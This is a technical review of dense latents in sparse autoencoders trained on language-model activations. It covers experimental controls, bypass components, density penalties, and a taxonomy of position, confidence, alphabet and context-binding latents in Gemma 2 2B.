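The control matched the number of latents but not the amount of variance removed. Dense latents probably account for more variance than an equal number of rare ones, so an SAE may produce dense latents for whichever directions vary most. Another workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, reports that dense latents align with principal directions of variance. In their fuller study, Sun and colleagues found this only partly true. One antipodal pair consistently reconstructed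 most of the first principal component, but the other dense latents did not lie mainly within the top five components. A control that removed a subspace with equal variance but few dense latents would settle whether variance explains the result.

Even with a better control, the experiment could not show that each dense latent matches one feature. Suppose 20 unrelated features, each active on 1% of tokens, all have a small component along the same direction. About 18% of tokens would activate at least one of them. An SAE with too few latents to represent them separately might learn one dense latent for the shared direction, and removing that direction would remove the latent. The same thing would happen if the model had stored a single dense signal there. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are such noisy mixtures, and say that telling them apart from true dense features is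 an open problem.

Two real dense signals create a different problem. Suppose $a$ and $b$ both vary on every token, with perpendicular directions $v_1$ and $v_2$. An SAE can use one antipodal pair along $v_1$ and another along $v_2$, with two latents active on each token. Or it can rotate both pairs by 45 degrees:

$$a\,v_1 + b\,v_2 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{v_1+v_2}{\sqrt2} + \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{v_1-v_2}{\sqrt2}$$

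The rotated code also uses two latents and has no error, but each latent mixes both signals. For rare features, the same rotation would increase L0, because a token with only $a$ present would need two active latents instead of one. With dense signals, an L0 penalty does little to favor the model's own axes.

*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* supports this concern. It found that SAEs trained from different starting weights learned nearly the same dense subspace but different dense latents within it. The subspace is therefore better established than any individual latent. Sun and colleagues did find plausible roles for some dense latents, such as tracking position and controlling the model's confidence, but explained fewer than half of the dense latents.

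### When one signal takes dozens of latents

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows how a real signal and a training artifact can occur together. A few tokens with enormous values create the high-variance direction that can inflate an SAE's score. This signal exists without an SAE, and a single antipodal pair could represent it exactly.

TopK SAEs usually represent the dominant direction $v$ with dozens of latents rather than one. For example, two latents whose directions lie 60 degrees to either side of $v$ can represent a signal of size $a$ along $v$ if each has the value $a$, because their sideways components cancel. This uses two active latents instead of one, but a TopK SAE with slots to spare incurs no penalty for the second latent or for larger values. The sideways components can point anywhere, so different training runs produce different latents.

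Across ten models, between 38 and 106 latents were partly aligned with the dominant direction in this way. Almost none reappeared in new training runs with different starting weights. In GPT-2, the researchers then added a small penalty on the size of latent values, which falls more heavily on tilted directions. Among the 50 latents whose removal harmed the model most, the share that reappeared between runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. In this case the signal came from the activations, but the particular latents depended heavily on the training objective.

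### Giving dense signals their own component

Instead of penalizing density, a dictionary can represent dense signals outside the sparse code. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the dense subspace, and let $\mu$ be the average activation. The reconstruction is then

$$\hat{x} = \mu + UU^T(x-\mu) + \text{SAE}\big((I - UU^T)(x-\mu)\big)$$

The middle term copies the dense part exactly and doesn't count towards L0. The SAE only has to reconstruct the rest.

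*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses this design with one direction, the first principal component, and calls it a bypass. In the affected models, the bypass raised the share of the 50 most important latents that reappeared between runs from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Part of its gain in reconstruction could come from its extra coefficient, so the researchers repeated the comparison with 63 sparse latents plus the bypass against 64 sparse latents. The bypass kept 68–80% of its gain in three models and nearly all of it in Qwen 2.5 7B.

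A less disruptive alternative was to start one GPT-2 latent along the dominant direction and then train normally, but this did worse. Although the typical number of partly aligned latents fell from 65 to 1, the share of variance left unexplained outside that direction rose from 14.9% to 16.5%.

The bypass results are only indirect evidence about dense latents in general, because a small number of tokens account for most of the variance along the dominant direction. A fuller test would put the whole dense subspace in $U$. Sun and colleagues had already built most of such a dictionary when they trained an SAE to reconstruct activations without that subspace. Adding the subspace back to the SAE's output would complete the dictionary, and one could then compare its reconstruction error with that of a standard SAE using the same total number of coefficients.

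Google DeepMind later used both approaches. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained SAEs for the Gemma 3 models with one penalty that keeps L0 near a target and another on high densities. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the second penalty prevented dense latents from forming. Their absence from these SAEs is therefore not evidence that Gemma 3 lacks dense signals.

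The same SAEs also use a version of Matryoshka training, which may work against the density penalty. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* argues that Matryoshka SAEs should be much better than standard ones at finding general, frequent concepts such as parts of speech. Nouns alone make up more than a tenth of most English text, so the density penalty would discourage a single latent for nouns.

The release also includes transcoders, which predict a feedforward layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing one activation. Some of them add a dense linear path, $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$, alongside the sparse latents. Google DeepMind found this path strictly beneficial and recommends it. An ordinary SAE can't use an unrestricted path, because the path could copy the input and leave nothing for the latents to reconstruct. The SAE would have to limit the path to a few directions, as the bypass does.

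For studying what a model represents, a separate component seems a better default than a density penalty. It keeps the dense subspace intact, including any multidimensional features, which a density penalty may scatter across many latents. But it doesn't explain the subspace, and choosing too many directions for $U$ would hide sparse features in it too. A density penalty is reasonable if the main goal is a list of easily described latents and slightly worse reconstruction is acceptable. Neither Smith and colleagues nor *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compared the two approaches directly.

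## What dense latents represent

The retraining experiment showed that dense latents depend on something in the model's activations. To find out what, Sun and colleagues examined published 16,384-latent SAEs for each layer of Gemma 2 2B. They sorted the dense latents they could explain into six classes, each with an automatic test.

| Class | Proposed signal | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4, in either direction |
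| Meaningful words | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | AUC above 0.75 |
| Context binding | The idea currently under discussion | More than 75% of changes under steering go the intended way |
| Nullspace | Confidence in the next token, and perhaps other signals | More than 20% of the encoder direction lies in the ten dimensions that affect the output scores least |
| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same character |
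| Principal component | Unknown | Cosine similarity with the first principal component above 0.75 |

The researchers chose these cut-offs for illustration, and a few latents pass more than one test.

### Variables that always have a value

A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge rarely activates because few texts mention the bridge. But every token has a position, and position always affects what is likely to come next. To predict a period, for example, a model has to represent how far it is into the sentence. It also needs a level of confidence for every prediction. Variables like these gain little from superposition, but a model with 2,304 dimensions has room for a few dozen of them.

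To find position latents, Sun and colleagues projected activations from 5,000 texts onto each dense latent's decoder direction. They then compared the projections with the distance from the last period, the last newline and the start of the text. Their threshold, a rank correlation of 0.4, is low, since it accounts for only 16% of the variation in ranks. The evidence is stronger for a layer-5 latent that tracks position within a paragraph. Its pattern stayed the same when they added line breaks in the middle of paragraphs, so it follows paragraphs rather than newline characters.

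The test can also miss position signals, because a rank correlation detects only a steady rise or fall. If a model stores position along a curve, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with character counts, the signal along some directions will rise and then fall, and its correlation with position could be near zero.

Sun and colleagues tested whether meaningful words predict when a latent is active, using 10,000 sentences with a part-of-speech label on every word. Single categories such as verbs predicted this poorly, so they merged nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into one category. The merged category had an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense latents in early layers, compared with 0.5 for guessing. For a yes-or-no predictor, the AUC is the average of the share of active tokens that are meaningful words and the share of inactive tokens that are not.

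The category is far from a perfect fit, and the researchers created it after narrower ones had failed. In one layer-2 pair, the first latent responds to words that carry much of the meaning, but the second responds to both proper nouns and words like "the" and "in".

Anthropic reported a similar result in a 2025 note, which examined the ten densest latents of a transcoder with 30 million latents, trained on a different model. Its researchers had often assumed that such latents were noise, but they found plausible meanings for six of the ten. Many concerned tokenization or grammar, including latents for content words, newlines, commas and places where a sentence is unlikely to end. The researchers were surprised that any interpretable dense latents remained, since a dictionary of that size had plenty of room to split them. The ten did not form opposite pairs, but this doesn't conflict with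 the results from SAEs, because a transcoder's latents describe steps in a computation, and the two ends of a stored line need not correspond to opposite steps.

### Confidence and the nullspace

A language model's unembedding matrix turns the final activation into a score for every possible next token. Some directions in the activation barely affect any score, and models store large values in this approximate nullspace. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how these values can still matter.

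Just before the unembedding, the model normalizes the activation by dividing it by its overall size. Let $x$ be the part that affects the scores and $n$ a perpendicular part in the nullspace. Apart from a constant factor, the scores are

$$\frac{W_U(x+n)}{\lVert x+n\rVert} \approx \frac{W_U\,x}{\sqrt{\lVert x\rVert^2+\lVert n\rVert^2}}$$

Making $n$ longer shrinks all the scores by the same factor, so their order stays the same but the prediction becomes less certain. Suppose only two tokens matter and their scores differ by 4. If the length of $n$ grows from zero to that of $x$, the gap falls to 2.83 and the probability of the leading token falls from 98% to 94%.

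Stolfo and colleagues tested this on six "entropy neurons" in GPT-2 small. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. They held each neuron at its average value, first letting the normalization adjust and then keeping it fixed. Fixing the normalization removed much of the entropy neurons' effect but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. They found similar neurons in other models, up to Llama 2 7B. When a text repeats an earlier passage, these neurons make the model less confident that the repetition will continue. *Context Copying Modulation* investigates whether they also regulate copying when the context conflicts with information stored in the model.

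The nullspace test's 20% cut-off is well above chance, since a random direction would have about 7% of its length in the ten chosen dimensions. Sun and colleagues found that 0.4% of latents in the layer-25 SAE passed the test. Three quarters of these were dense, and those made up 40% of the SAE's dense latents.

The researchers then removed some of these directions from the activations. A few changed the output entropy much more than 50 random latents did. Removing the most influential latent lowered the entropy, so that latent normally makes the model less confident. The effect was much smaller when they froze the normalization, as the formula implies. The activation of this latent and its opposite partner also correlated strongly with entropy on ordinary text.

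This is good causal evidence that one dense signal helps regulate confidence, but the evidence doesn't extend to the whole class. Removing some of the other nullspace latents had a negligible effect. Sun and colleagues speculate that these may track something else, such as attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their content.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) replaced the normalization in GPT-2 models with a fixed scaling and fine-tuned the models to adapt. The confidence neurons became inactive, which is further evidence that they depend on normalization. But the models' prediction loss was only about 0.03 to 0.1 higher than the best comparison model's, so GPT-2 can apparently do almost as well without this mechanism.

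### Letters and the direction of greatest variance

Some dense latents in a model's last layer raise or lower the output scores of many tokens with the same first letter. Sun and colleagues found 114 alphabet latents at layer 25. Only 21 of them were dense, but they made up 20% of the layer's dense latents. The others tended to be more specific. For example, a latent for tokens starting with "br" was active on 0.6% of tokens, while the one for R was active on 16%.

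Only a few percent of English words begin with R, so the dense R latent must often be active when the next word starts with another letter. It may make small adjustments whenever R is a possibility. The test can't confirm this. It uses the latent's weights to work out which scores the latent would change, but doesn't measure whether those changes matter to the model's predictions.

The principal-component class groups latents by direction rather than meaning, and the latents close to the first principal component had no obvious interpretation. SAEs trained on layer 12 with other dictionary sizes and sparsity levels also had latents of this kind, but not many more of them.

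### From early layers to late layers

The classes appear at different depths. Latents for meaningful words are common in the first few layers, and latents for position within a sentence or paragraph are prominent before layer 10. Context-binding latents appear in the middle layers, and nullspace and alphabet latents become common just before the output. Latents for position within the whole text appear throughout the model.

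Sun and colleagues also measured the principal angles between different layers' subspaces, each spanned by the layer's latents active on more than 20% of tokens. These angles are near 0 degrees for shared directions and 90 degrees for perpendicular ones. Layers 0 to 4 shared much of one dense subspace, and layers 10 to 22 shared much of another. The last few layers differed from both. Subspaces spanned by randomly chosen non-dense latents were nearly perpendicular from layer to layer.

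The stable middle subspace suggests that the same signals persist through many layers. This doesn't show that every layer uses them, because anything written to the residual stream stays there until a later layer changes it.

### Directions whose meaning depends on the text

Context-binding latents are the most serious challenge to the usual way of reading an SAE. They stay active over long runs of tokens, and the active member of an opposing pair often changes when the topic does. In one text, one latent of a layer-12 pair was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, one was active on healthcare and the other on a press conference.

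Sun and colleagues suggest that these directions work like registers in a computer, which hold different contents at different times. If so, a latent has no fixed topic, and a label based on one text may not fit another. Someone who used the latent to monitor a model for talk about casinos would also get alerts about healthcare.

They tested this by steering:

1. Give Gemma 2 2B a text of at least 400 tokens, and collect the passages on which each latent in a pair is active.
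2. Generate three continuations, one without steering and one steered towards each latent. To steer, remove the pair's subspace from the activation at the last token, then add the chosen direction at twice the strength it had earlier in the text.
3. Ask another language model whether each continuation is more like the first latent's passages, more like the second's, or unclear.
4. Count how often steering changes this judgement, and how many of the changes go the intended way.

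One layer-13 pair got 81.5% of the changes right, and one layer-12 pair got 76.5%. Steering that only disrupted the text would probably get about half right, so these directions influence what the model writes about next.

The researchers then varied the passages they showed the judge. For the 11 highest-scoring pairs, the judge answered "unclear" 2% to 5% of the time when the passages came from the same text, and 53% to 80% of the time when they came from other texts. This is good evidence that the latents don't represent fixed topics. If a latent always stood for casinos, its passages from other texts would also be about casinos, and the judge could still make the comparison.

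But the latent could still have a fixed meaning too abstract to name easily, such as "the particular thing under discussion, as opposed to the background". In an article about a casino, steering towards this property would produce more about the casino. Passages from other texts would share the property but not the topic, so the judge would again find them unclear. Both explanations predict the result, and Sun and colleagues concede that they can't rule out the second.

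Written descriptions of the latents leave the same ambiguity. The researchers asked a language model to describe the layer-12 casino latent from five passages at a time. When all five came from one text, the model gave precise descriptions, such as a particular book series or band. When they came from different texts, its descriptions were vague, and seven of the ten examples in the paper contained the word "specific". The vagueness may hint at a common property, or it may be what a language model writes when five passages have nothing in common. Repeating the procedure with random directions, and with latents known to represent something abstract, would show how much vagueness to expect in each case.

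The two explanations may also be closer than they seem. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) found directions that have one general meaning but refer to different content in each text. Zhou gave models short lists of facts, such as that Alice eats an apple and Bob eats a pear, with a question about one of the people. Changing the question from Alice to Bob changed the activation at the end of the prompt. Averaging this change over many lists gave a vector that steers the model from the first fact to the second.

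Zhou then added vectors of this kind to questions about new lists of four facts. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the intended fact from the new list 84.1% of the time, Gemma 3 4B 53.9% and Llama 3.1 8B 36.2%. Random vectors of the same length almost never produced it. The vector points to the second fact in every list, but this is hard to see from the answers alone, which might be a pear for one list and amaranth for another. If context-binding latents work like this, each does have a fixed meaning, which is a role that each text fills differently.

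Zhou didn't study dense latents, and following the topic of an article is a different task from looking up a fact in a list. The vectors also worked less well in short paragraphs with unrelated sentences between the facts, where the success rates were 44.5%, 42.4% and 14.0%.

Models can't keep track of many items by order alone either. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how nine models retrieve linked items, such as a person and the food they love. In lists of 20 pairs or groups, position largely determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the models' behavior, and the models relied more on the items themselves. A single pair of dense latents would be even more limited, since its two directions can separate only two ideas at a time.

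### Slowly changing context

Any topic lasts for many tokens, so long runs of activity alone are not evidence of registers. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *Priors in Time* that the 500 activations before a token span a subspace containing up to 80% of the variance in the token's own activation. In a model as wide as Gemma 2 2B, 500 random directions would capture about 22%.

Ordinary SAEs represent this slow part less well than the fast part. Lubana and colleagues split activations into slowly and quickly changing components with equal energy, and compared the pattern of similarities between tokens in each component with the pattern in the SAE's code. The code scored 0.54 for the fast component and 0.35 to 0.37 for the slow one, where 1 means the patterns are the same. They then built a dictionary that predicts each activation from the earlier ones and uses sparse latents for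 the rest. Its predicted part scored 0.75 for the slow component and grouped the tokens of a story by event.

A signal can change slowly without being dense. If every topic had its own direction, a latent for casinos would be active for long stretches of a few texts and inactive in all the others. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) trained a fifth of an SAE's latents to have similar values on neighbouring tokens. These latents grouped exam questions by subject, while the rest grouped words by part of speech. Sparse latents can therefore represent at least some slow content. A context latent is dense only if the model reuses one direction for many topics or the direction stands for a property that most texts have.

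Averaging activations over time also brings out content that changes slowly. In 2026, Anthropic trained an SAE on activations averaged over a whole turn of a conversation. A language model judged that this SAE's latents described the turn more completely than an ordinary SAE's latents 77% of the time. The ordinary SAE's latents were better for telling one turn from another, partly because they often picked out particular words.

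### The dense latents without an explanation

The six classes cover fewer than half of the dense latents overall. Coverage is higher in layer 25, where the nullspace and alphabet classes account for about 60% of the dense latents if the two classes don't overlap. This figure overstates how many of these latents have been explained, because a latent can belong to the nullspace class without having any known function.

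The taxonomy also comes almost entirely from one model, with one dictionary size and one sparsity level per layer. Anthropic's note supports the grammatical latents, and the work on neurons supports confidence regulation, but nobody has repeated the context-binding test on another model.

Some of the unexplained latents may be noisy sums of sparse features, and others may mix two dense signals. Even the position latents that track distance from the last period often also track distance from the last newline.

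In extreme cases, training must be responsible for the dense latents. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that typically only 0.02% to 0.04% of an SAE's latents are active more than 90% of the time, which would be three to seven latents in a dictionary of 16,384. But in one JumpReLU SAE for a Pythia model, the share was 10.18%. That would be almost 1,700 latents in a dictionary of the same size, far more than a few variables such as position and confidence could explain.
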